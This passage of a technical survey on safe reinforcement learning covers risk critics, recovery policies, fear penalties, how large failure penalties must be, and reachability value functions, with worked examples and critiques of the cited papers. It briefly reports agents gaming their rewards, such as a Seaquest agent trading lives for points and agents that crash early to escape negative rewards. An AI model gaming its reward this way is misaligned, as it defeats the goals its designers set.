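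Srinivasan and colleagues draw the next action in the learning target from the unmasked policy, although in theory the critic should estimate risk under the masked one. They explain that a new critic rates most actions as likely to fail, so the mask would wrongly reject many safe ones. The critic therefore estimates risk under a policy that the agent never follows while the mask is on.

They tested SQRL in three simulated settings:

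- An agent with randomly disturbed movements had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer way round.
- A four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. In another version, the friction under its feet rose by 25% instead.
- A five-fingered robot hand learned to turn a cube by a quarter turn and then had to turn it an eighth further without dropping it.

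The comparison methods included the same learning algorithm without a critic, a method that optimises for the worst cases, and one that uses several value networks to make cautious estimates. With SQRL, the agent fell into the lava in 1% of cases while learning the new task. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and roughly three times as often without the critic. The agent also dropped the cube least often with SQRL, but it rotated the cube better without a critic. These rates cover only the second stage of learning and exclude failures during pre-training.

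In the lava task, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. Srinivasan and colleagues present the threshold as a way to choose how much risk to accept. Because of discounting, it also changes how early the alarm comes. With the discount factor of 0.65 that they list for this task, an inevitable failure scores above 0.05 when it is up to six steps away, but above 0.2 only when it is within three steps.

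### Handing control to a recovery policy

An action mask can only choose among actions that the task policy proposes. If that policy has led the robot into danger, it may propose nothing that would get the robot out. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train a separate recovery policy whose only aim is to lower the predicted risk. Their method, Recovery RL, works as follows:

1. The researchers collect recordings that contain failures. In the navigation tasks, they place the agent at various points and steer it into the nearest obstacle.
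2. They train the risk critic and the recovery policy on these recordings before the agent starts on its task.
3. At each step of the task, the task policy proposes an action and the critic scores it. If the score is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.
4. The critic and both policies continue to learn from the new experience. The task policy learns as though its own proposal had led to the outcome.

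The recovery policy comes in two versions. One is a neural network trained to output the action with the lowest risk score. The other uses a learned model of the environment to plan several steps ahead and picks the plan with the lowest total risk.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier safe-learning methods, including SQRL, on six simulated tasks. In the object extraction tasks, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its failures, after adding 1 to both to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method.

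The ratio can exaggerate differences between methods that rarely fail. A method with 99 successes and no failures scores 100, but with one failure it would score 50. The researchers also tuned the discount factor and the threshold for Recovery RL and used the same values for the other methods, which may have disadvantaged them. However, every method with a risk critic started from the same training data, so the difference probably comes mostly from how each one used its critic.

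Recovery RL was also tested on a real surgical robot arm. The arm had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacle, guided only by camera images. Recovery RL scored about three times better than the next best method, but the test included only two other methods and three runs of each.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also counted how many of the failures happened while the recovery policy was already in control. A high share means that the critic detected the danger but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure, while a low share means that the critic did not detect the danger. The table gives the results for the version without a planning model. The fourth column is calculated from each task's discount factor and threshold.

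| Task | Recorded steps (failures) | Discount factor, threshold | Alarm for a certain failure | Failures during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 (1,163) | 0.5, 0.15 | 2 steps ahead | 83% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 (3,466) | 0.65, 0.1 | 5 steps ahead | 72% |
| Object extraction | 20,000 (363) | 0.75, 0.25 | 4 steps ahead | 95% |
| Object extraction, moving obstacle | 20,000 (896) | 0.85, 0.35 | 6 steps ahead | 55% |
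| Surgical robot arm | 6,000 (649) | 0.55, 0.05 | 5 steps ahead | 0% |

In most of the simulated tasks, the critic usually raised the alarm before a failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the alarm could call a human supervisor when no good recovery policy is available. But they note that a late alarm counts here as a failure of recovery. The alarm distances in the table are short, so some of these robots may already have been unable to avoid failure when recovery began. In every failure on the real robot, the critic had failed to detect the danger.

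In the object extraction task, performance fell sharply when the critic and the recovery policy started without the recordings of failures, but much less when both had the recordings and stopped learning during the task. Results remained good with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000. If failures were as common in the smaller set as in the larger one, it contained only about 18 of them.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

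SQRL and Recovery RL both need examples of failure before the real task begins. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, assume only a signal that indicates when the agent has failed. Their agent can start the task with no earlier data, before the critic has had much chance to learn which actions are risky, so they train the critic to overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions.

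The critic Q_C learns by minimising this loss:

α · ( E over recorded steps[ Q_C(s, a) ] − E over the policy's choices[ Q_C(s, a) ] ) + ½ · E over recorded steps[ ( Q_C(s, a) − y )² ]

The last term is the usual squared difference from the learning target y. The term in brackets lowers the scores of recorded actions and raises the scores of actions that the current policy would choose in the same states, and α sets how strongly it does so. If the policy chooses an action about as often as the action appears in the recordings, the two effects cancel out. If the policy favours an action that the recordings rarely contain, its score rises.

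For a table of states and actions, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the exact size of the change:

Q_C(s, a) = y + α · ( π / D − 1 )

Here π is the probability that the current policy takes the action, and D is the action's share of the recorded steps in that state. For example, suppose the recordings contain braking 90% of the time and accelerating 10% of the time, while the current policy accelerates 60% of the time. With α = 0.05, the scores become:

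| Action | D | π | Learning target y | Score Q_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Brake | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The estimated risk of accelerating is now much higher, while the estimate for braking is slightly below its target. The average estimate over the actions the policy chooses rises from 0.08 to 0.22, so the method overestimates risk on average but not for every action. The exceptions matter because a shield checks actions one at a time. However, the underestimated actions are the ones that appear often in the data, so their targets should be fairly reliable.

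When the agent acts, it draws an action from its policy and checks the score. If the score is too high, it draws again. In practice, the program makes up to 100 draws and falls back on the lowest-scoring action if none passes. The threshold depends on recent results:

threshold = (1 − γ) · (χ − average failures per episode in the last round)

The designer sets χ, the failure probability allowed per episode. If the agent failed more often than χ in the last round, the threshold is negative and no action with a valid probability score can pass. The agent then takes the least risky action it can find. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also penalize risk in the policy's updates and limit how far each update can change the policy. They use these constraints to derive a bound on the probability of failure.

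The method was tested on five simulated tasks. In two, a point or a car had to avoid traps in a maze. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block either without toppling it or without letting it leave a marked area. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The method was compared with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, that same algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure, a standard method for constrained problems, and a critic made of several networks.

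Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures during training than earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. The standard constrained method and the multi-network critic also eventually brought failures close to zero, but took longer. The results come from only four runs per method.

Failures still happened when the researchers set χ to zero, which they attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. Average failures dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Overestimating risk therefore did not remove the need to learn from failures. In this method, those failures happen during the real task unless the designers supply earlier data.

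### Predicting failure within a fixed time

A more recent method replaces bootstrapping with labels taken from complete recordings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train networks to predict whether a walking robot will complete the next H steps without a failure. After each run, the program labels every step according to whether a failure followed within H steps. They call the result a critic, but it is a classifier by the definition used here because its labels do not depend on its own estimates.

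Unlike discounting, the fixed horizon doesn't lower the label for more distant failures within it. If H is 25, a failure that is certain to happen in 20 steps gets the same label as one that is certain to happen in two. The program does give distant failures less weight in training, because the link between a state and a failure is less certain when more time separates them. Failures beyond the horizon don't affect the label.

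Choosing H involves a similar trade-off to choosing γ. Ju and colleagues found that 25 steps, or half a second, worked best for a simulated four-legged robot. With 50 steps, the predictions were harder to learn and the shield tended to interfere too much. (The list of settings in the same paper gives H as 5, so it is unclear which value some of the other experiments used.)

A single network may make confident but wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations, so the method trains five to predict the probability of staying safe. It combines their predictions using conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of them. With five networks and a share of 40%, that is the average of the two lowest predictions. For example, if the predictions are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the combined estimate is 0.55, compared with an ordinary average of 0.77.

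The shield then adjusts the robot's action instead of blocking it. It calculates how a small change in each part of the action, such as the command to one joint, would affect predicted safety, and makes the smallest correction that should keep predicted safety from falling too fast. Disagreement among the five networks makes the safety estimate more cautious, but it also relaxes the shield's constraint and weakens the correction.

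Ju and colleagues compared their predictor with their own version of SafeFall, a 2025 system that predicts falls in humanoid robots. They trained on flat ground and then tested with stronger pushes on both flat and uneven ground.

| | Fixed-horizon predictor, flat | SafeFall, flat | Fixed-horizon predictor, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed dangers | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
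| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Warning before failure | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The new predictor missed fewer dangers than SafeFall and gave earlier warnings, but raised more than four times as many false alarms. At 50 steps per second on flat ground, it warned 0.6 seconds before the fall, compared with 0.24 seconds for SafeFall. This comparison somewhat favours the new method, because SafeFall only has to trigger a protective fall, which requires less warning. The error rates should also be treated with some caution, because Ju and colleagues report an overall accuracy of about 62% for both predictors on flat ground. That is too low to be consistent with such small error rates if all the figures describe the same cases.

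In simulated tests of the whole system, the robot stayed upright more often with the new shield than with ordinary training or with a shield that checks only one step ahead. The advantage was largest when disturbances were frequent.

Labels from recordings still depend on the policy that produced the recordings. If the shield keeps a stumbling robot from falling, the program labels the earlier states safe, even though the robot might have fallen without the shield. Old recordings can also make the predictor overestimate risk. Ju and colleagues keep past failures in a separate store and draw 80% of each training batch from it, so that the networks can still recognize rare dangers as the robot improves. Many of those failures come from earlier, less capable policies, and the current policy may be able to recover from the states that led to them. Drawing so many failures also raises the predicted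 risk above the true frequency, so an output of 0.5 does not mean that half of such states lead to a fall.

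## Penalties for predicted danger in the learning target

A designer can subtract a penalty from the learning target whenever an action leads to a state that the estimator scores as dangerous. This changes the agent's goal, whereas a shield only blocks dangerous actions. The penalty lowers the action's Q-value, and further updates lower the values of earlier actions that lead towards it. After training, the agent can act without the estimator. However, the dangerous action is still allowed, so the agent will take it if the reward outweighs the penalty.

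### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016) describes an early method of this kind, intended to stop agents from forgetting their failures. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, trains on past steps from a replay buffer. As the agent learns to avoid failures, records of them drop out of the buffer. Later updates can then raise the values of the actions that caused them, and the agent fails again. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that it should not. A large negative reward for failing does not solve this problem, because the reward drops out of the buffer with the rest of the record.

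Their method adds a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to failure within k steps, where k is called the fear radius. When a run ends in failure, the program puts the last k states into a danger buffer and all earlier ones into a safe buffer. If a run fails after 200 steps and the radius is 20, the danger buffer gains 20 states and the safe buffer gains 180. Because failures are rare, the program can keep its danger states, so the fear model does not forget them.

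The fear model F trains on equal numbers of states from the danger and safe buffers, which inflates its scores. Suppose the danger buffer holds 2,000 states and the safe buffer 98,000, and the agent is close to an edge in 200 of the danger states and 980 of the safe ones. Only 17% of these near-edge states came shortly before a failure. But training draws each danger state 49 times as often as each safe state, so F learns a score of about 0.91 for states near an edge.

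The DQN then learns from this target:

y = r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

If the run ends in failure at s′, the target is r − λ, where the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. The published target omits the discount factor γ, although the accompanying theory includes it. With a reward of 1, a best next value of 5, λ = 0.5 and F(s′) = 0.6, the penalty lowers the target from 6 to 5.7. Large fear factors made training less stable, so the program raises λ gradually from zero.

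The penalty applies to every step that ends near danger. The DQN therefore keeps receiving it even when the replay buffer contains no failures.

### Results in five games

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show how a DQN can forget a good policy. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each action moves the player 0.01 to the left or right, with random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, so it is highest near the top, but the player falls off at either end. A good policy moves right when the position is below some threshold and left when it is above. The DQN found a good policy quickly, but with more training it began always moving right, over the edge. With a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs.

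In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns 1 point per step. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN failed at a steady rate. Intrinsic fear did far better with a radius of 20. With a shorter radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed often. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a score above zero only in the last five steps before a failure, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, and Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent learned more from these graded scores.

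A short radius fails because it may cover only doomed states. In the braking example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second can no longer avoid a crash once it is 75 metres from the obstacle. If the agent makes ten decisions per second and never brakes, the car covers 60 metres in its last 20 steps, so a radius of 20 would label only doomed states. The radius has to exceed 25 to include any state from which the car can still stop. Penalties in doomed states cannot teach the agent a better action there, because none exists. They can help only by lowering the values of earlier actions through repeated updates, and those values are stored in the same network that is prone to forgetting.

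A very long radius causes the opposite problem, since the danger buffer then fills with harmless states. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying failures more often without a fear model, but this did not improve on the DQN. They conclude that the agent needs a zone of danger around each failure.

They then tested three Atari games, counting each lost life as a failure, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5:

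- In Asteroids, the agent pilots a ship that shoots asteroids. Intrinsic fear raised the reward and reduced the number of lives lost.
- In Freeway, a chicken must cross a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. The DQN never scored within the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross.
- In Seaquest, a diver shoots fish and must surface for oxygen. Reward rose, but the agent lost lives about as often as before.

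Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agent may have learned to trade lives for points. With these settings, the penalties before a lost life total at most about 3 points, so a risky manoeuvre that earns more can still be worthwhile.

### How much return the penalty can cost

A penalty on danger could make the agent so timid that it performs badly. The first theorem in the paper limits this loss. Let J(π) be the average reward of a policy π, with later rewards discounted and each reward between 0 and 1. Let π* be the best policy without the penalty and π̃ the best policy with it. If π* is in the danger zone with probability at most ε, then:

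J(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − λε

With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the average reward falls by at most 0.005. With λ = 40, the fear factor from Adventure Seeker, the limit is 0.4 for the same ε. It reaches 1, the largest possible loss, when ε is 0.025.

The same reasoning shows what happens to danger. Let D(π) be the average fear score along a policy's path. Each policy is the best by its own standard, so two inequalities hold:

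J(π̃) − λD(π̃) ≥ J(π*) − λD(π*)

J(π*) ≥ J(π̃)

Rearranging the first and adding the second gives:

λ · [ D(π*) − D(π̃) ] ≥ J(π*) − J(π̃) ≥ 0

So the new best policy has no more expected fear than the old one. If it earns less reward, its expected fear must be lower. With λ = 0.5, if average reward falls by 0.01, average fear must fall by at least 0.02.

This argument assumes a fixed and exact fear model and an agent that finds the best policy. A real fear model starts untrained and makes mistakes, and a DQN may never reach the best policy. The argument compares only perfectly trained agents, so it does not cover failures during training and cannot explain why the Adventure Seeker agent stopped forgetting.

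Lowering the total fear score also does not necessarily reduce failures. Suppose the fear model gives every danger state a score of 1 and every other state a score of 0. Over 1,000 steps, one policy spends 100 steps in danger states and fails on 1% of them, for a total fear score of 100 and one failure. Another policy spends 50 steps in danger states but fails on 10% of them, for a total fear score of 50 and five failures.

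### Errors in the fear model

The second theorem allows for a fear model fitted to N examples. It limits the return, after subtracting the fear penalty, that the agent loses because of the model's errors. Designers may also train with a discount factor γ_plan that is smaller than γ, the one they use to judge the result, because planning less far ahead can reduce the damage from a wrong model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is of the order of:

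λ · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_plan) · (VC + log(1/δ))/N + (γ − γ_plan)/(1 − γ_plan)

Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of classifiers can fit. Only the first part of the loss vanishes with more data, although the theorem is worded as if the whole loss does. With γ = 0.99 and γ_plan = 0.9, the second part is 0.9 for any N, almost the whole range of the original rewards. The appendix recommends γ_plan = γ when the estimated error is small, which makes the second part zero.

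The theorem also requires a lot of data. The proof bounds the classification error by 3,200 · (VC + log(1/δ))/N. With δ = 0.05, guaranteeing an error below 1% takes more than 4 million examples for a very simple family with VC = 10, and more than 320 million for VC = 1,000. Experiments may need far fewer, since such bounds cover the worst case, but the theorem does not explain the good results of models trained on small samples.

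The theorem also assumes that the training examples come from the states that the final agent visits. In practice, each update of the fear model changes the agent's policy, and the new policy visits other states. The appendix adds a term for this:

λ/(1 − γ_plan) · Σ over states of | new visit frequency − old visit frequency |

The sum is zero if the agent keeps visiting the same states and reaches 2 if it moves to entirely different ones. More data cannot reduce this term. It disappears only if the policy converges, which the theorem does not guarantee.

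### A highway agent with a rule and a predictor

Baheri and colleagues, who name intrinsic fear as the closest earlier work, combined a learned penalty with the Ford gap rule. Their agent drives on a simulated three-lane highway with up to six cars around it. It chooses among eight combinations of speed and lane commands. The reward has three terms, for speed, lane position and distance to the car ahead. Each is 0 at best and falls towards −1. The speed term, for example, is:

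exp( −(speed − desired speed)² / 10 ) − 1

A car that is 5 metres per second too slow therefore gets −0.92 for speed. If the reward at each step is the sum of the three terms, it lies between −3 and 0.

The learned part is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. The team first trained an agent without this module and recorded its driving. They then trained the network on the recordings to predict the next k states from recent states and actions. It stays fixed while the main agent learns, and each training step works as follows:

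1. The agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value or, now and then, a random one.
2. The gap rule checks the action. If the check fails, the program stores the rejected action in a collision buffer with a large negative reward, and the car executes a fallback action.
3. The program checks the outcome. If it breaks the rule, the step goes into the collision buffer with the same negative reward. Otherwise, it goes into a safe buffer with its ordinary reward.
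4. The recurrent network predicts the next k states, and the gap rule checks each of them. If any prediction fails, the program stores the step in the collision buffer with a second negative reward.
5. The Q-network trains on a batch of steps, half from each buffer.

For a step from the safe buffer, the learning target is r + γ · Q̂(s′, a*), where a* is the action that the main network rates highest in s′ and Q̂ is the target network. For a step from the collision buffer, the target is the negative reward alone, as in the earlier Ford system, but here even a predicted violation removes the future value. In intrinsic fear, a predicted danger lowers the target but leaves the future value in place. A false alarm on the highway therefore does more harm than one in intrinsic fear, because it replaces the agent's estimate of future value with a single penalty.

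As written, the algorithm can also put the same step in both buffers. If the car is safe now but the network predicts a violation, the step gets an ordinary target in the safe buffer and a penalty in the collision buffer. Suppose the ordinary target is −10, the penalty is −50 and training draws the two copies equally often. The Q-value then settles near −30, so the agent learns a smaller penalty than the designers chose.

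The predictor learned from an older agent's driving. It may forecast a violation because the older agent usually kept its speed in such situations, even if the new agent would brake. Baheri and colleagues suggest retraining the predictor on the new agent's driving at intervals, for example after every 100 episodes.

Baheri and colleagues trained the agent for 3,500 episodes of up to 200 steps each. The version with both modules earned more reward than the versions with only the rule or with neither. In 3,000 evaluations after training, the agent with both modules had significantly fewer collisions than the agent with only the rule. Some collisions remained, and they became more frequent as traffic increased. The team says that even one collision is unacceptable in a self-driving car. The predictor changes rewards and never overrides an action, so the improvement must come from what the agent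 learned during training.

### How large a penalty has to be

Baheri and colleagues describe their negative rewards as large but do not give the values in their list of training settings. For a deterministic system, a short calculation gives a size that is always large enough.

Let P be a penalty that the agent pays once, at the moment of failure, after which the run ends. Suppose an unsafe action leads to failure after n steps. At best, the agent collects the highest reward, r_max, on each of those steps and then pays P:

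best unsafe return = r_max · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) − γⁿ · P

At worst, a safe agent collects the lowest reward, r_min, forever:

worst safe return = r_min/(1 − γ)

The agent always prefers the safe action if the second number is larger than the first. Solving for P gives:

P > (r_max − r_min)/(γⁿ(1 − γ)) − r_max/(1 − γ)

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* proves the same condition in another form, with a penalty C at every step after failure instead of a single penalty P. The two penalties are equivalent if C = P(1 − γ). The proof uses the longest possible time from a doomed state to failure in place of n.

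With the highway rewards of −3 to 0, the condition gives these minimum penalties:

| Steps until failure, n | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 |
| 5 | 51 | 315 |
| 10 | 86 | 332 |
| 20 | 247 | 367 |
| 37 | 1,480 | 435 |

A good predictor allows a smaller penalty because the penalty can come earlier. The highway agent trains with γ = 0.9. If the penalty comes only at the crash, ten steps after the fatal decision, it has to exceed 86. If a correct prediction triggers the penalty at the time of the decision, 30 is enough.

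A larger discount factor preserves more of the penalty at earlier decisions, but it also gives more weight to a long series of bad rewards, which the agent could escape by failing. In the table, γ = 0.9 needs a smaller penalty than γ = 0.99 for failures up to 20 steps away, but a larger one for failures 37 steps away.

These figures assume the worst case. Massiani and colleagues derive a tighter bound from the lowest value an agent can get while acting optimally within the safe set. They prove that if the system is deterministic and every doomed state leads to failure within a fixed time, there is a finite penalty threshold above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every state in the safe set and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further therefore does no harm in theory.

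Massiani and colleagues give the example of a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, where it can stay without losing more. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 point per unit of time while falling and then breaks. Suppose the shelf has length 1, the robot's speed is 0.2, and a reward one time unit away counts for 37% of its full value. To deter the robot from driving off, the penalty for breaking must exceed 4.4 if the fall takes 1 time unit, 13.7 if it takes 2, and 39 if it takes 3. If the penalty were applied as the robot left the edge, 2 would be enough in all three cases. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise that when one state from which failure is unavoidable leads to another, the penalty should be applied to the earlier one.

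The penalty threshold also depends on the ordinary rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. They first rewarded only the target orbit, and any penalty above zero worked. When they gave 1 point for being near the right height at any speed, the agent could collect points in doomed states, and the penalty had to reach 111. When they instead deducted points for high speed and for using the thruster, even within the safe set, the penalty had to reach 136.

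### Rewards that make failure attractive

If all rewards are positive and failure ends the run, the agent already loses future reward by failing. With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, the formula gives a minimum penalty of zero for an immediate failure. Failure spares the agent further losses if all rewards are negative. A highway agent that expects a return of −30 from continuing to drive gets a higher return by crashing if the crash penalty is only 20.

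This may have happened in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), which trains a robot arm to reach a goal between pillars. In early runs, a collision ended the episode, and the agent without an extra safety term ended up colliding in every episode. Six of the eight terms in the paper's final reward are penalties, and the default collision penalty is only 0.2, so the agent could well have lost less reward by ending the episode early than by continuing. The final design lets the simulated arm pass through the pillars and applies the collision penalty at every step the arm spends inside one.

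*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes a related problem in its training method, which multiplies each reward by 1 − δ, where δ is a probability of termination that depends on how badly the robot violates a constraint. This should discourage violations, but it also shrinks negative rewards. If the robot would normally lose 2 points for using too much power, a violation with δ = 0.75 reduces that penalty to 0.5 points. The paper solves this by making every reward zero or positive, for example by rewarding the robot for saving power.

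Standard test tasks also differ in how they penalize failure. *SafeExplorer* (2026) lists the agent's reward on the step where it fails. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, that reward includes a penalty of 1. In the Go1 task, the reward is 0. In Ant, the agent still receives its usual bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus small penalties for movement and contact. An algorithm that fails more often in one task than in another may do so only because the penalty there is weaker.

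### Large penalties and learned models

A neural network trains badly when the penalty is very large, so the designer cannot simply choose an enormous penalty and ignore the threshold, as theory would allow. If the penalty is 1,480 and ordinary rewards lie between −3 and 0, the network's error on a crash may be 1,000 when its error on a normal step is 1. Training minimises the squared error, so that one crash counts as much as a million normal steps. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) cites earlier findings that too large a penalty causes numerical instability, while one that is too small may no longer enforce the constraint. Some designers therefore train in stages of increasing difficulty.

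The proof by Massiani and colleagues also fails for neural networks. It requires the values of safe and doomed states to be independent, so that a penalty can lower the values of doomed states without affecting those of safe states. In a network, both depend on the same weights. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* extends its own result to an agent that learns a model of its environment. The model predicts a set of possible next states for each action, and the theorem assumes that this set always contains the true one. The learning target then uses the worst state in the set:

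y = r + γ · min over predicted s′ of max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The paper proves that this update is still a contraction and that the value it converges to never exceeds the true value. If some action has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ) under this pessimistic estimate, the theorem guarantees that the agent's preferred action is safe. In unfamiliar states, the model's predictions have to cover many possible outcomes, so there may be no such action and therefore no guarantee.

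The algorithm the team tested departs from the theorem. It trains several networks to predict the next state and averages over their predictions, because using the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore. It looks ten steps ahead and recalculates the penalty from the rewards seen so far. The team tested it on four simulated robots, which failed by falling over or, in one case, by hitting the ground with the head. Over five runs per method, the algorithm matched or exceeded the rewards of SQRL, Recovery RL and two other methods, with a fraction of their failures. Larger penalties reduced the remaining failures further but slowed learning.

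### Why chance defeats a fixed penalty

All these thresholds rely on actions with certain outcomes. Suppose a car is stuck behind a lorry. Staying there gives a return of −4, and overtaking gives −2 unless it ends in a crash, which costs P. If the probability of a crash is p, overtaking has the higher expected return whenever:

p < 2/(P − 2)

The agent accepts a crash risk of up to 2.4% when the penalty P is 86, 0.2% when it is 1,000, and two in a million when it is 1,000,000. A larger penalty lowers the risk the agent will take for the same gain, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

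An appendix to *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* sketches a version for random systems, where the penalty is meant to make every action with a failure risk below p better than every action with a risk of p or more. It assumes that actions in the second group lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting formula divides by qγᴴ − p, which is negative because q cannot exceed p, as the appendix also notes. If the highest reward is zero or above, as on the highway, no penalty satisfies the original inequality, because one action may have a risk just below p and another just above it. Their expected penalties are then almost equal, and a small difference in reward can reverse the order.

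A penalty also cannot reliably hold an agent to a permitted level of risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that can stay where it is or take a risky action that earns 1 point and then leads to failure. The risk limit allows the risky action with a probability of 10%. The agent always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions have the same value, so the agent has no reason to choose the permitted 10% over any other probability.

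Randomness can also come from the agent. Many algorithms use entropy regularisation, a bonus for varied behaviour whose strength is called the temperature. The resulting policy gives every action some probability, including fatal ones. If an agent has two actions and the safe one is worth 5 points more, it takes the unsafe one 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 7.6% of the time at a temperature of 2. *Viability of Future Actions* proves that no finite penalty removes this risk entirely, although a large enough one makes it as small as the designer wants. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most probable action in each state of the safe set is also safe, so an agent that always takes that action after training avoids failure. This result, too, requires a system without randomness of its own.

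The bonus has the useful side effect of teaching an agent to keep its distance from a cliff, where it has fewer safe actions to vary between. In the paper's tests, which used penalties of 90 and 500 on a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot, agents trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger random disturbances. At high temperatures, however, the hopping robot sometimes learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

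A designer also can't escape the problem by letting the penalty grow without bound. *The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models under a limit on their worst-case cost, proves that unbounded growth drives the probability of a violation to zero if the limiting problem has an optimal policy with finite value. This condition holds if some policy never violates the limit. If every policy has some chance of a violation, as every driver on a public road has some chance of a crash, then all policies end up with a value of minus infinity, and the penalty no longer distinguishes a careful driver from a reckless one.

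## Value functions that track the worst safety margin

A penalty for danger is one term in a sum of rewards, so enough reward can outweigh it. Control engineers use another kind of value function for safety, which tracks only the lowest safety margin reached during a run. The safety margin g(s) is negative in failure states and zero or positive everywhere else. Some papers use the opposite sign, but the formulas below all treat negative as unsafe.

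### From a sum to a minimum

Suppose a robot's margin is its distance from the nearest wall in metres, or −1 if it has hit one. One run keeps a margin of 2 for 100 steps. Another keeps a margin of 10 for 99 steps and then hits a wall. The margins add up to 200 in the first run and 989 in the second, so an agent that maximises the sum prefers the run that crashes. The worst margins are 2 and −1, so an agent that maximises the worst margin prefers the safe run.

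A cost that counts only violations avoids this mistake, but a positive ceiling on the total still allows some violations. Ganai and colleagues consider this the main drawback of constrained Markov decision processes. Discounting allows even more violations under the same ceiling. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation after 300 steps adds only 0.05 to the total, so a policy that always fails at that point satisfies a ceiling of 0.1. The designer also has to tune the ceiling for each environment.

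The safety value replaces the sum with a minimum. For a system without randomness, it is:

V(s) = max over policies of ( min over t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ) )

Here s₀ = s, and sₜ is the state after t steps. The inner minimum is the worst margin along the trajectory, and the outer maximum is the value of that margin when the agent acts as safely as it can. The safe set contains exactly the states with V(s) ≥ 0.

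In the braking example, the car needs 75 metres to stop. The margin is the gap in metres, and the calculation lets it fall below zero if the car runs out of room. From 100 metres away, the car can stop with 25 metres to spare, so V = 25. From 70 metres away, it is 5 metres short even under full braking, so V = −5, although the present margin is 70.

An agent can learn this value step by step because a minimum over a whole run splits into two parts. The worst margin from s onwards is the smaller of the present margin g(s) and the worst margin from the next state s′ onwards. The agent's action cannot change g(s), so it should choose the action that leads to the best V(s′). This gives:

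V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The equation resembles the Bellman equation for rewards, with a minimum in place of the addition.

### Why repeated updates can get stuck

The addition in the ordinary Bellman equation comes with a discount factor, which makes the update a contraction. The minimum has no such factor. Consider a car that stays parked in a safe place with a margin of 1. Its next state is the same as its present one, so the update replaces V by min{1, V}. The right answer is 1, but other starting guesses never move:

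0.5 → 0.5 → 0.5 → …

−3 → −3 → −3 → …

The two guesses stay 3.5 apart, and every number up to 1 satisfies the equation. An agent that underestimates the parked car's safety can therefore keep predicting indefinitely that the car will become unsafe.

In a small system, starting a table at V = g and applying exact updates solves the problem. After k updates, the table holds the largest worst-case margin achievable from each state over the next k steps. These values never rise, and if the number of states is finite, they stop changing once they are correct. A neural network starts with arbitrary errors and makes new ones during training, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

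Another solution is to limit the period the value covers. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) computes values for a fixed number of remaining steps, working backwards from the last one, so it needs no discount factor. However, the values don't show whether the system stays safe after that period.

### A discount that restores the contraction

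Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, changed the equation so that ordinary reinforcement learning methods could solve it:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

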